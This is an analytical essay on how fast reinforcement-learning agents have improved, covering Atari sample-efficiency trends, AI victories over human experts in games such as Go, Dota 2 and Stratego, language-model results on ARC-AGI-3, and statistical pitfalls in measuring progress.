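EfficientZero also did about as well as or better than an agent that received the simulator's exact state in three simple robot-control tasks. MuZero's search needs a short list of possible actions, so the researchers divided each continuous force into five levels. This would be impractical for a robot with many joints.

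### The dispute over EfficientZero

Within days, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, were arguing about what the result meant. Christiano expects progress to come in small steps when many people work on a valuable problem. Yudkowsky thought EfficientZero was a large improvement on a system that DeepMind had worked on seriously, in the line of research most relevant to general AI. If so, it was evidence against Christiano's view.

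Yudkowsky argued that the gain in score was a poor measure of the improvement, and wanted to know how many more samples the previous best agent would have needed to catch up. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated about four times as many. At the same number of frames, MuZero had roughly 50% of the human score and EfficientZero had 190%, so if MuZero's score kept rising linearly, it would need 190/50 = 3.8 times the data to match EfficientZero. But learning curves on Atari often level off, which would make the true figure higher.

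Christiano also suspected that the gain was more than 4x, but a gain that large would not have surprised him much. He guessed that sample efficiency had improved by about 4x, 2x and 4x in three successive years, which seemed ordinary for a benchmark that people were actively working on. He also thought MuZero was the wrong comparison, because DeepMind had not tuned it for such a small budget and SPR, from a much smaller academic group, already beat it. Combining SPR's richer predictions with MuZero's search was an obvious way to do better, but the search was hard to reimplement, so few academics had tried.

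Yudkowsky answered that if researchers had neglected such an obvious improvement here, they might also neglect the one that leads to general AI. Christiano replied that anything close to transformative AI would attract far more people and money than low-data Atari. Atari scores can show whether EfficientZero was off-trend, but they can't settle this part of the argument, which is about how much effort goes into different problems.

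The median score on the benchmark did not grow faster after July 2020. SimPLe, the first agent on the benchmark, had a median of 14.4% in March 2019. SPR had 41.5% 16 months later, in July 2020, and EfficientZero had 109% after another 16 months. The median grew 2.9-fold in the first period and 2.6-fold in the second. Growth in the mean did speed up, from 1.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

Progress was also faster by Yudkowsky's preferred measure, the number of samples needed. In 2023 an agent called BBF reached human level with about as many samples as EfficientZero. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reports that this was a fifth of the samples SR-SPR needed. SR-SPR is an improved version of SPR, so SPR presumably needed at least as many. EfficientZero therefore improved on SPR by about 5x or more in 16 months, while a doubling every 11 months would have given 2.7x.

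In 2021, Dorner judged that EfficientZero was a bit better than he would have expected that year, but not extremely off-trend. The numbers support his judgment. Christiano's idea of ordinary progress was already fast. His figures of 4x, 2x and 4x multiply to 32x in three years, whereas an 11-month doubling time gives about 10x.

### Later records

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* returned to all 57 games with an agent called MEME, which beat the human benchmark in every one within 390 million frames, or 75 days of play. Agent57 had needed 78 billion frames. Agent57 learns 32 playing styles, from cautious to highly exploratory, but it uses each stored game to train only the style that produced it. MEME uses each stored game to train all 32. It also calculates the targets for its predictions with its newest network instead of a delayed copy, so the predictions reflect a rare reward sooner. That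 tends to make training unstable, so MEME ignores updates that would push a prediction too far from the delayed copy's.

The 200-fold gain depends on the slowest game, because the count stops only when the agent has passed the human in every game. The median gain was smaller, at 35-fold, and individual games ranged from 9-fold in Road Runner to 721-fold in Skiing.

BBF, short for "Bigger, Better, Faster", reached human level on Atari 100k without planning. It updates its network eight times per step, 32 times as often as DQN, and the network is much larger than DQN's. Either change can hurt performance, because a network that trains repeatedly on little data overfits to its early experience. BBF prevents this by partly resetting its network at regular intervals and relearning from the stored games. When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged SR-SPR's network without BBF's other changes, its scores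 fell sharply. BBF also used less compute than EfficientZero, taking 10 hours on half of one A100 GPU, while EfficientZero took 8.5 hours on four GPUs and about 512 processor cores.

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) ran DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks without changing its settings. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. DreamerV3 learns a world model and then practises inside it, on imagined sequences of 16 steps. On a set of 3D navigation tasks, it beat earlier agents with a tenth of their data, though those agents were not designed for data efficiency. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a staged curriculum. Scientific American (2025) reports that it takes around nine days of continuous play to find a diamond,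 compared with 20 to 30 minutes for an expert.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended EfficientZero to continuous actions. The agent can't list every possible force on a joint, so it samples some from its current policy and some from a more spread-out version of that policy, then searches among those.

The table shows scores on Atari 100k. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of all results, so the easiest and hardest games don't dominate it.

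| Agent | Date | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | Mar 2019 | 44% | 14% | – |
| SPR | Jul 2020 | 70% | 42% | 34% |
| EfficientZero | Nov 2021 | 194% | 109% | 102% |
| DreamerV3 | Jan 2023 | 112% | 49% | – |
| BBF | May 2023 | 225% | 92% | 105% |
| EfficientZero V2 | Mar 2024 | 243% | 129% | about 126% |

The 126% is an estimate from the game-by-game scores that Wang and colleagues list. The same method gives 104% for EfficientZero, close to its official 102%. The listed scores also give a mean of 268% and a median of 123% for EfficientZero V2, which don't quite match the published averages. EfficientZero also restarts levels early to get more varied data, which Hafner and colleagues think makes it hard to compare with other agents.

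### Doubling times after 2020

Schwarzer and colleagues also tested BBF on 55 Atari games, which makes it possible to extend Dorner's series. After two hours of play, BBF roughly matched DQN's final performance using 1/500 as much data. With a less compute-intensive setting and ten times as much play, it matched the level that Rainbow reaches with 20 times more data.

| Target | Agents compared | Reduction in samples | Months | Doubling time |
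|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN's level, 26 games | DQN (Feb 2015), EfficientZero (Nov 2021) | 500x | 81 | 9.0 months |
| DQN's level, 55 games | DQN (Feb 2015), BBF (May 2023) | 500x | 99 | 11.0 months |
| Rainbow's level at 80 million frames, 55 games | Rainbow (Oct 2017), BBF (May 2023) | 20x | 67 | 15.5 months |
| Human level in all 57 games | Agent57 (Mar 2020), MEME (Sep 2022) | 200x | 30 | 3.9 months |

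The second and third rows closely match Dorner's estimates. He found a doubling time of about 11 months for DQN's score and 15 to 18 months for the two hardest targets. The stall he saw in 2020 didn't last, and sample efficiency on Atari continued to double about once a year until at least 2023.

This calculation is rough. Each row uses only two agents, so it can't show whether the rate changed between them. Dorner used medians over 57 games, while Schwarzer and colleagues used interquartile means over 55 and made the games slightly unpredictable by sometimes repeating the agent's last action. They describe BBF as matching DQN's performance after 256 hours of play, which would imply a 128-fold reduction in play time and a doubling time of 14 months. None of the comparisons holds compute fixed.

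The 3.9-month figure is the least representative. Agent57 was designed to pass the human benchmark in every game, even if that took an enormous number of frames, so there was a lot of waste to remove. MEME's 35-fold gain in the median game implies a doubling time of 5.8 months.

### Simulated robots

The trend for robots that learn from images probably did not hold. In the DeepMind Control Suite's Walker Walk task, Dorner's 4.5-month doubling time implies that by March 2024 an agent would have needed only 100 to 200 samples to score 400 out of 1,000. Wang and colleagues were still testing agents on this task after 100,000 samples, which would make little sense if a few hundred were enough. With 100,000 samples, EfficientZero V2 scored 889, compared with 539 for CURL, from 2020.

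Scores rose across the suite. On 20 image-based tasks with 100,000 or 200,000 samples, CURL averaged 437, DreamerV3 499 and EfficientZero V2 726. When agents received the simulator's exact state instead of images, EfficientZero V2 averaged 723, slightly below the 741 of an earlier agent, TD-MPC2.

These scores can't be turned into a reliable doubling time because they show what agents achieved with a fixed number of samples, not how many samples they needed to reach a fixed score. Published results for the same agent also differ. On the Cartpole Swingup task, Ye and colleagues report a score of 582 for CURL after 100,000 steps, while Wang and colleagues report 765, a gap as large as several years of progress.

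### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent low-data results on Atari look more like small refinements. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) trained five copies of BBF together and averaged their predictions. This raised the interquartile mean on Atari 100k from 84% to 96% but used about eight times the compute. Both scores are below BBF's published 105% because the runs used two updates per step instead of eight to save compute. A single BBF network about as large as the five copies combined scored only 72%.

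Other work from 2026 is hard to place in the series. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports an agent that scores 17 in Breakout and 1,320 in Asterix after 100,000 steps, while EfficientZero V2 scored 400 and 61,810 two years earlier. It compares the agent with SPR and DreamerV3 but not with BBF or EfficientZero V2. *From Observations to Events* (2026) tests new world-model agents on Atari 100k against DreamerV3 and similar systems. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) uses ten difficult games and 200 million frames. Someone may have beaten EfficientZero V2 since 2024, but these papers were not successive attempts at one record.

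Some researchers are also changing what an agent learns from. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that practises inside a world model that can acquire general knowledge from video. Sample efficiency is hard to define for such an agent. If it learned only from recordings and practice inside the world model, it would use no new samples, so 1/S would be infinite no matter how much video it had watched.

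### Why scores flattened

From EfficientZero to EfficientZero V2, the median score on Atari 100k rose by 18% in 28 months. At that pace, the score would take almost ten years to double, whereas it had previously doubled in 11 months. EfficientZero may have been a jump, but it did not start a faster trend.

Saturation is part of the reason. EfficientZero V2 beats the human in 15 of the 26 games and scores 20.8 out of a possible 21 in Pong. Pong is near the middle of its results, and a perfect score there is only 118% of the human level. The median can't double unless several other games overtake Pong by a wide margin.

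But agents still have much room to improve in the other games. EfficientZero V2 scores below 35% of human level in ten of them, and in Private Eye it scores 100 points to the human's 69,571. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from human level, with every score above 100% counted as 100%. It was 58% for SPR, 37% for EfficientZero and 34% for BBF. EfficientZero V2's game-by-game scores also give about 34%, so its higher average came almost entirely from games where agents were already strong.

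Two hours may be too little for an agent that starts with no knowledge. In a game like Private Eye, it has to find distant rewards by chance before it can learn how to get them, while a person already knows what a detective or a clue is. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* questions whether some games can be solved from scratch with so little experience. MEME learned all 57 games, but it used 975 times as many frames. If sample efficiency doubled every 11 months, closing that gap would take nine years from 2022. Any minimum number of samples needed to learn from scratch would not apply to an agent that brought knowledge from elsewhere, so the limit could be on training from scratch rather than on RL in general.

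The third possibility is that fewer people are trying. One of the field's two branches now works on language models, and Atari has become a test for general models. *AtariBench* (2026) had vision-language models, which take both images and text, play the games. RL agents trained for a single game still ranked first in 14 of the 16 games where the benchmark compared them. This suggests that general models had not made specialized agents obsolete when researchers left Atari, and that researchers left because language models have much more valuable applications.

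These explanations predict different things. If the benchmark is saturated, progress should continue on harder games. If agents already learn from as few samples as possible, progress should stop even when many capable groups are working on it. If researchers have moved on, progress should resume when they return. The persistent optimality gap suggests a real difficulty in the hardest games, but there have been too few comparable attempts since 2024 to tell a hard limit from a lack of effort. The flattening is therefore weak evidence that RL methods as a whole are improving more slowly.

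### The claim that RL research stagnated

Some researchers have argued that the whole field stagnated. *Towards Deployable RL* attributes the stagnation to overfitting to particular benchmarks, working on the wrong goals, theory detached from practice, unequal resources and a lack of experimental rigour. It proposes that researchers work on real problems instead of trying to beat benchmarks.

A reply, *On RL Stagnation*, accepts some of these criticisms but argues that RL has progressed steadily in niches. People tend to compare RL with language and image models, which impress by matching human ability. RL systems have surpassed human ability in some narrow fields. AlphaGo Zero found new ideas in Go in 2017, and AlphaTensor found faster ways to multiply matrices in 2022. This progress is easy to miss because few people need either.

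The Atari results contradict the strongest version of the stagnation claim, at least up to 2023. Sample efficiency was still doubling about once a year, and the gains extended beyond the games researchers had tuned for. Schwarzer and colleagues tested BBF's components on 29 games outside Atari 100k, and they generally helped even more there. The stagnation claim is more convincing if it is about usefulness, since better Atari scores don't show that RL works on problems people want solved.

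The reply is also weak, because a list of successes several years apart can show that a field is productive but not that its progress is steady. It more usefully suggests measuring training time instead of the number of samples, because faster experiments speed up research. BBF took slightly longer to train than EfficientZero, at 10 hours against 8.5, but needed far less hardware. The five-copy version used about eight times as many GPU-hours as a single BBF for a 14% higher score, so it would train far more slowly on the same hardware.

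## How quickly agents overtook human experts in competitive games

Researchers compare Atari agents with a games tester's scores, but in Go, Dota 2 or drone racing an agent can compete against the world's best humans. Those humans are a harder target, and we can also measure pace by the time between the first serious system for a game and one that plays better than any human.

### Elo ratings

Go and chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, which converts the gap between two ratings into an expected score. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0:

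expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 1 / 1.316 = 0.76, or about three wins in four games. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a straight rising line on a chart of Elo over time means the odds are growing exponentially.

According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the rating of the best chess program rose fairly steadily from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress. This is probably the same jump that the group's wider survey dates to 2007.

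### Go before and after AlphaGo

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first Go program to 1968. Programs played better than human beginners by 1987 and better than the best human in 2017, so crossing the human range took more than 30 years.

The 2017 date for AlphaGo overtaking human experts has to be inferred, because AlphaGo played only three games that May against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. In October, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version, a gap of about 363 Elo points. Even if the May version would have won only 11% of games in a long series against Ke Jie, the October version should have been at least his equal.

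It is harder to say how fast Go programs were improving before AlphaGo, because early programs rarely entered tournaments and so had no ratings. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, instead collects public games between programs and rated humans, but the hardware in those games ranged from 2-core laptops to AlphaGo's 1,202 processors.

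Handicap games show roughly how fast Go programs improved. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and in August 2008 the program MoGo needed nine of them to beat a professional. In March 2012 a program called Zen beat a top professional with four. That is a gain of five stones in 43 months, or 1.4 a year. DeepMind equates one amateur rank, which is roughly one stone, with 230 Elo points, so programs were gaining about 320 points a year. Progress then stalled, and programs still needed four stones to beat top professionals in 2013 and 2014, which lowers the average for 2008 to 2014 to about 205 points a year.

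AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. DeepMind rated that version at 3,140 and Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs, at 1,929. The 1,211-point lead equals about four years of progress at the faster rate and six at the slower one.

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that much of AlphaGo's lead over other Go programs came from resources. He pointed to DeepMind's own tests, which varied the hardware while keeping the algorithm fixed. With 48 processors and one GPU, AlphaGo had a rating of about 2,200, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen. With 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, its rating was well over 3,000. On the smaller machine, its lead over Crazy Stone was about 270 points, or roughly one year of progress.

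DeepMind also put unusual effort into AlphaGo, with a team of 15 to 20 people that included experts in computer Go. At Facebook, one or two people were building a rival, darkforest, which had gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months by using neural networks. When DeepMind compared AlphaGo with other programs, it left out the latest versions of darkforest and Zen. Brundage concludes that AlphaGo was impressive but less of a leap than it looked.

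Whether AlphaGo came early or late depends on which trend it is compared with. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted superhuman play within four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. AlphaGo was therefore slightly late by the 2011 trend, but several years early by the slower trend that followed.

However, using 280 GPUs well is partly an achievement of the algorithm, which weakens Brundage's hardware argument. Nobody had shown that Crazy Stone would have gained as much from them. Later versions of AlphaGo also improved while using less hardware to play. AlphaGo Zero, the October 2017 version, learned entirely from games against itself and played on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips. DeepMind gave it an Elo rating of 5,185, about 2,040 points above the version that beat Fan Hui two years earlier. The gain was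 about 1,000 points a year, three to five times the earlier rate.

Progress accelerated within this one well-funded project, but it is uncertain by how much. The new ratings came largely from games between versions of AlphaGo, and rating differences between such similar programs can exaggerate the gain against other opponents. AlphaGo Zero also played 29 million games against itself in 40 days of training, so the hardware savings applied only to playing matches, not to training.

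### From AlphaZero to physical sports

In December 2017 DeepMind generalised the method in AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. That figure understates the computation involved, because 5,000 chips were generating games in parallel, for a total of 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip. Computers had already overtaken humans at chess by then, as IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion in 1997.

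Dota 2 is a team game in which players see only part of the map, and an average match lasts about 20,000 moves, compared with 150 in Go. OpenAI's first bot beat professionals one-on-one in August 2017. By July 2018 its five-player successor, OpenAI Five, was playing 180 years of Dota a day. *Thoughts on Esport AIs* estimates that it had played about 3,000 years by then. OpenAI Five lost to professionals that August. In April 2019, after about 45,000 years of play, it beat the world champions 2–0.

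*Thoughts on Esport AIs* predicted that if OpenAI released the system publicly, someone would find a strange strategy to beat it, even if professionals could not. OpenAI let the public play it for a few days in 2019. It won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games, but 29 teams beat it at least once.

DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, beat two professionals 5–0 each in matches that the company revealed in January 2019. Players objected that it could see more of the map at once than a human and act in bursts too fast for a human. DeepMind then restricted it to a camera view and tightened the limits on its actions. By October 2019, the revised agent ranked above 99.8% of active players, but still below the very best.

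In Stratego, each player hides the identity of 40 pieces. DeepMind's DeepNash won 84% of its games against expert players online in 2022 and reached third place in the site's all-time ranking. In November 2025, Samuel Sokota and colleagues presented Ataraxos, which beat one of the game's most successful players by 15 games to 1, with 4 draws. Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train, while earlier efforts had cost millions. If the saving was between 300-fold and 1,000-fold, the cost halved every four to five months over the 41 months between the two systems. Cheaper hardware accounts for some of that drop.

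Diplomacy requires players to negotiate alliances and sometimes break them. Meta's Cicero (2022) used a language model to negotiate and a planner trained partly by self-play to choose its moves. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. These results do not show that it was better than the best players.

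Sony's GT Sophy lost a team race in the driving simulator Gran Turismo to leading players in July 2021, then won the rematch in October. The University of Zurich's Swift flew a real drone against three human champions in June 2022 and won 15 of 25 races. It had trained in simulation for less than an hour on one workstation. In a DeepMind study from August 2024, a table tennis robot won 13 of 29 matches, beating every beginner and losing to every advanced player.

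The table starts from the first neural or learning-based system where one is easy to identify. "Not reached" means the listed result was not above the best humans.

| Game or sport | Starting point | Result | Time | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | DeepMind's first neural Go program, Dec 2014 | AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, May 2017 | 29 months | 29 million games (AlphaGo Zero) |
| Chess | – | AlphaZero beat Stockfish, Dec 2017 | Humans already behind | 44 million games in 9 hours |
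| Dota 2 | One-on-one bot, Aug 2017 | OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Apr 2019 | 20 months | About 45,000 years of play |
| StarCraft II | First DeepMind agents, Aug 2017 | AlphaStar above 99.8% of players, Oct 2019 | Not reached | Human games, then 44 days of self-play |
| Gran Turismo | Record solo lap times, Aug 2020 | GT Sophy won a team race, Oct 2021 | 14 months | About 45,000 hours of driving |
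| Drone racing | AlphaPilot contest, Dec 2019 | Swift beat three champions, Jun 2022 | 30 months | Under an hour on one workstation |
| Diplomacy | First neural agent, Sep 2019 | Cicero in the top 10%, Nov 2022 | Not reached | Human games and self-play |
| Stratego | DeepNash, Jun 2022 | Ataraxos beat a top player, Nov 2025 | 41 months | A few thousand dollars |
| Table tennis | – | DeepMind's robot at amateur level, Aug 2024 | Not reached | Simulation and human play data |

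### Whether the intervals are shrinking

In order of completion, the five finished intervals are 29, 20, 14, 30 and 41 months. They fell until 2021 and then rose, so they show no steady trend towards faster victories. A dramatic acceleration appears only if Go is measured from 1968 and the other games are measured from modern learning systems. But Stratego programs also existed long before DeepNash, and measuring from those would lengthen Stratego's interval by many years.

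Even with a consistent starting rule, the selection of games would bias the comparison. Teams pick games that look within reach and drop projects that stop being worth the money, so a list of famous victories leaves out most of the slow cases. The order of the games matters too. Stratego came late partly because hidden information makes it hard, and its 41 months may reflect that difficulty and the small number of people working on it more than the pace of RL research.

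Developers also changed the contests to make them manageable. The Dota 2 champions could choose from only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes. OpenAI Five received positions and health values directly instead of reading them from a screen, and each of its five networks instantly received all the information available to its teammates. Swift raced on a single track that it had practised in simulation. An agent that wins under such rules has beaten the best humans at part of the game, and beating them at the full game might have taken years longer.

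Budgets also rose. OpenAI Five's accumulated experience grew about 15-fold in the nine months before it beat the champions, so its quick gains are weak evidence of how fast the algorithms were improving. The Stratego result is better evidence of algorithmic progress because the new system was stronger and far cheaper, but it is only one comparison.

How long an agent spends near human level also depends on the measure. Brundage suggests that humans span a fairly small range of possible skill, since extra hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional level. Grace found that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to champion. Both can be right, because a gap that took decades to cross with slowly improving software and cheap computers can be small for a laboratory that can use a hundred times more hardware.

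### What experts expected for Atari

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI could outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. *Atari early* (Grace, 2020) reports a median forecast of a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. Agent57 passed the human baseline in all 57 benchmark games in March 2020, about six years earlier than the median 50% forecast.

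The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Atari made hundreds of games, so 57 are not "all" of them, but Grace thinks they are probably enough because researchers had picked 50 of them at random from a longer list. Only about 20 people answered each version of the question. Events with a 10% chance do happen, so a single early result is weak evidence that the respondents were too cautious in general.

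Forecasts for Go had varied just as widely. Rémi Coulom, who designed Crazy Stone, expected programs to need another decade to beat the best humans. Michael Bowling, who had led work on computer poker, told Brundage in 2015 that it would take five years at most. A milestone that arrives earlier than predicted also doesn't imply that progress accelerated, because experts can underestimate a constant rate of progress.

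### Language-model agents in unfamiliar games

The agents in the table practised the game they were tested on, often for far longer than a human lifetime. Agents built on language models can start a game without such practice, but in 2025 they were still slow. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took 813 hours to finish the role-playing game Pokémon Blue, and about half as long on a second run. A person needs a few dozen hours. Pokémon tests whether an agent can pursue a goal over thousands of steps, but it is a poor test of how well an agent handles an unfamiliar game, because the internet is full of guides to it.

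ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of original turn-based games that give the agent no instructions, rules or stated goals. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions, and must work out what counts as winning. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that developers can't train on them.

The score measures efficiency by comparing the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number a human needs on a first attempt. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the formula squares this efficiency, so an agent that finishes a level in twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. Squaring makes weak agents look worse and the later rise look steeper. The last column below shows the square root of each score, which is the agent's efficiency if it was equally efficient on every level.

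| Model release or test | Model | Score | Equivalent efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 6% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | 28% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 55% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% | 79% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard setup | 81.2% | 90% |

"Setup" here means the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and stores its notes. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the harness also preserved its internal reasoning between moves, and the cost of running it fell from $26,000 to about $19,000. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it scored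 70.3% on the standard harness, behind Fable 5.2.

Models therefore went from below 1% to roughly human efficiency in just over five months, a much shorter interval than any in the table of games. The comparison makes their progress look slightly faster than it was, because developers had seen a preview of the benchmark in summer 2025. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* also describes a later change to the human baseline, which was originally the second-best human result and depended too much on luck. Scores from different months may not be exactly comparable.

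It is also unclear how much of the gain came from RL. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens in the game and uses it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%, with no change to its weights. The researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, which helped, but the gain is far too large to come from that alone. Existing models were evidently capable of much higher scores than they first got.

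Astra seems to behave similarly. ARC Prize found that it turned new games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, welcomed this as a genuine advance. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key unknown is how robust the ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

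The ability has not spread evenly either. Among models released between September and November 2026, Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% on ARC Prize's leaderboard, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at most 5.81% and Claude Haiku 5.5 only 2.82%. Yet the winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, which required entries to be open source and run offline, scored 72.56%.

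## How much of the reported improvement is real

ARC-AGI-3 scores changed when ARC Prize revised the human baseline or a team wrote a better harness, with no change to the model. Older RL results have similar problems. These faults distort a trend mainly when they change over time.

In the table below, true sample efficiency doubles every year. The other columns show what a researcher would measure under three kinds of error.

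| Year | True efficiency | Always 3 times too high | Overstatement grows 1.5-fold every year | Same growth, but only after year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 27 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 48 | 81 | 36 |

A constant error makes the level wrong but leaves the doubling time at 12 months. An overstatement that grows steadily shortens the doubling time to 7.6 months throughout, so the rate is wrong but doesn't accelerate. In the last column, the doubling time drops from 12 months to 7.6 partway through, just as it would if progress had really accelerated.

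### Random seeds and small numbers of runs

Training an RL agent involves a lot of chance, including the network's starting weights and the agent's random moves. A number called the random seed determines these choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO, a common algorithm for simulated robots, ten times on the HalfCheetah task, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves differed enough to look like results from two separate algorithms. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep RL paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

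Scores also depend on how an algorithm is coded. Three published implementations of TRPO scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah after two million samples. Changing the activation function, the formula that each unit of the network applies to its input, raised the first score to 3,041. Dorner's lower target on this task was 2,000, so a detail that many papers barely discuss could decide whether an algorithm reached it.

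*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) measured how much published median scores on Atari 100k could vary between sets of runs. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues ran five well-known agents 100 times each and found that the medians of small samples drawn from those runs varied a great deal. Detecting a 25% improvement in the median took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100. Even when they compared two sets of 100 runs of the same agent, SPR, the medians could differ by 20%.

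They recommend the interquartile mean with a confidence interval. Suppose an agent plays four games, with two runs of each:

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 15% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 110% |
| D | 400% | 800% |

The ordinary mean is 185%, almost all of it from game D. The interquartile mean drops the lowest two and highest two of the eight scores and averages the rest, which gives (30 + 50 + 70 + 110) / 4 = 65%. To get the interval, a computer draws two runs for each game at random, allowing the same run twice, and recalculates the interquartile mean. It repeats this thousands of times. The lowest possible result is 50% (30% twice for B, 70% twice for C) and the highest is 80%. Each comes up about one time in 16, so the middle 95% of results run from 50% to 80%. A rival agent with a published score of 72% might therefore not be better. Real intervals need more than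 two runs per game, but Agarwal and colleagues found that about ten are enough for this method to work well.

Several published comparisons did not survive:

- CURL had reported a higher median than DER, a retuned version of Rainbow. But CURL's test procedure resembled taking the best score reached during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way, it came out far ahead of CURL.
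- On the longer Atari benchmark, the intervals for C51 and DQN overlapped once DQN used Adam, a newer method of adjusting the network's weights.
- On six image-based tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they claimed to beat.

Dorner found his shortest doubling times, four to nine months, on image-based control tasks, and his series drew on several of the algorithms in the last result. Some of those doublings may therefore reflect lucky runs.

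Random error affects a record more than an average, because the highest score is likely to be a lucky one. If ten equally good agents have scores that vary with a standard deviation of 10%, the best score will be about 15% too high on average. With 100 such agents, it will be about 25% too high. A tenfold increase in the number of papers would therefore raise the record by roughly 9% even if the agents didn't improve. This addition to the measured rate is tiny compared with a doubling every year.

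### Changing test conditions

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, so the same sequence of moves always produced the same game. Machado and colleagues tested a program that exploits this, called the Brute, which ignores the screen and memorises sequences of moves that scored well. In the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, about twice DQN's 3,501.

They then introduced "sticky actions", which give the game a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's score dropped to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. This suggests that DQN had learned to react to the game rather than just memorise moves. But researchers measured older Atari scores under inconsistent rules. Some ended a training game when the agent lost one life, and others waited until it had lost them all. Many reported the score of the best version of the agent seen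 during training, which hides any later collapse and favours lucky results.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, tested Rainbow under Machado and colleagues' stricter rules. On a scale where the human world record is 100%, Rainbow's median score was 2.61%, compared with 4.20% in its published results. That 1.59-point difference is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between Rainbow and DQN under the same rules. A change in test conditions could therefore hide or double the measured gain from almost three years of algorithmic progress.

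Time limits have a similar effect. In easy games such as Atlantis, the agent never dies, so its score depends mainly on how long the researchers let it play. A 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute limit. Several leading agents have almost identical scores in these games because they all hit the limit.

Lenient evaluation rules inflate scores, but they distort the measured rate of improvement only if the rules change partway through a series. A move to stricter rules would make progress look slower than it was, and a move to looser ones would produce a jump that an analyst could mistake for a better algorithm.

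### The human baseline

The tester whose scores count as 100% on Atari was far from the best human player. Toromanoff and colleagues converted the world records for 58 games to this scale. The records had a median of 4,400% and a mean of 99,300%, compared with roughly 200% and 800% for the Rainbow agent.

The Atari game Alien is a typical case. *GDI* (2021) lists 227.8 points for random play, 9,491.7 for Rainbow and 251,916 for the world record. Using the record as the human score gives Rainbow (9,491.7 − 227.8) / (251,916 − 227.8) = 3.7%, barely better than random play. Using the score of the usual human tester, about 6,900, gives it roughly 140%, which counts as "superhuman".

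This is a serious problem for claims about when agents reached human level. Toromanoff and colleagues' agent, Rainbow-IQN, beat the world record in only 4 of the 58 games. Agent57 beat the tester in all 57 games in 2020, but the date at which agents beat the best players in every game would be much later.

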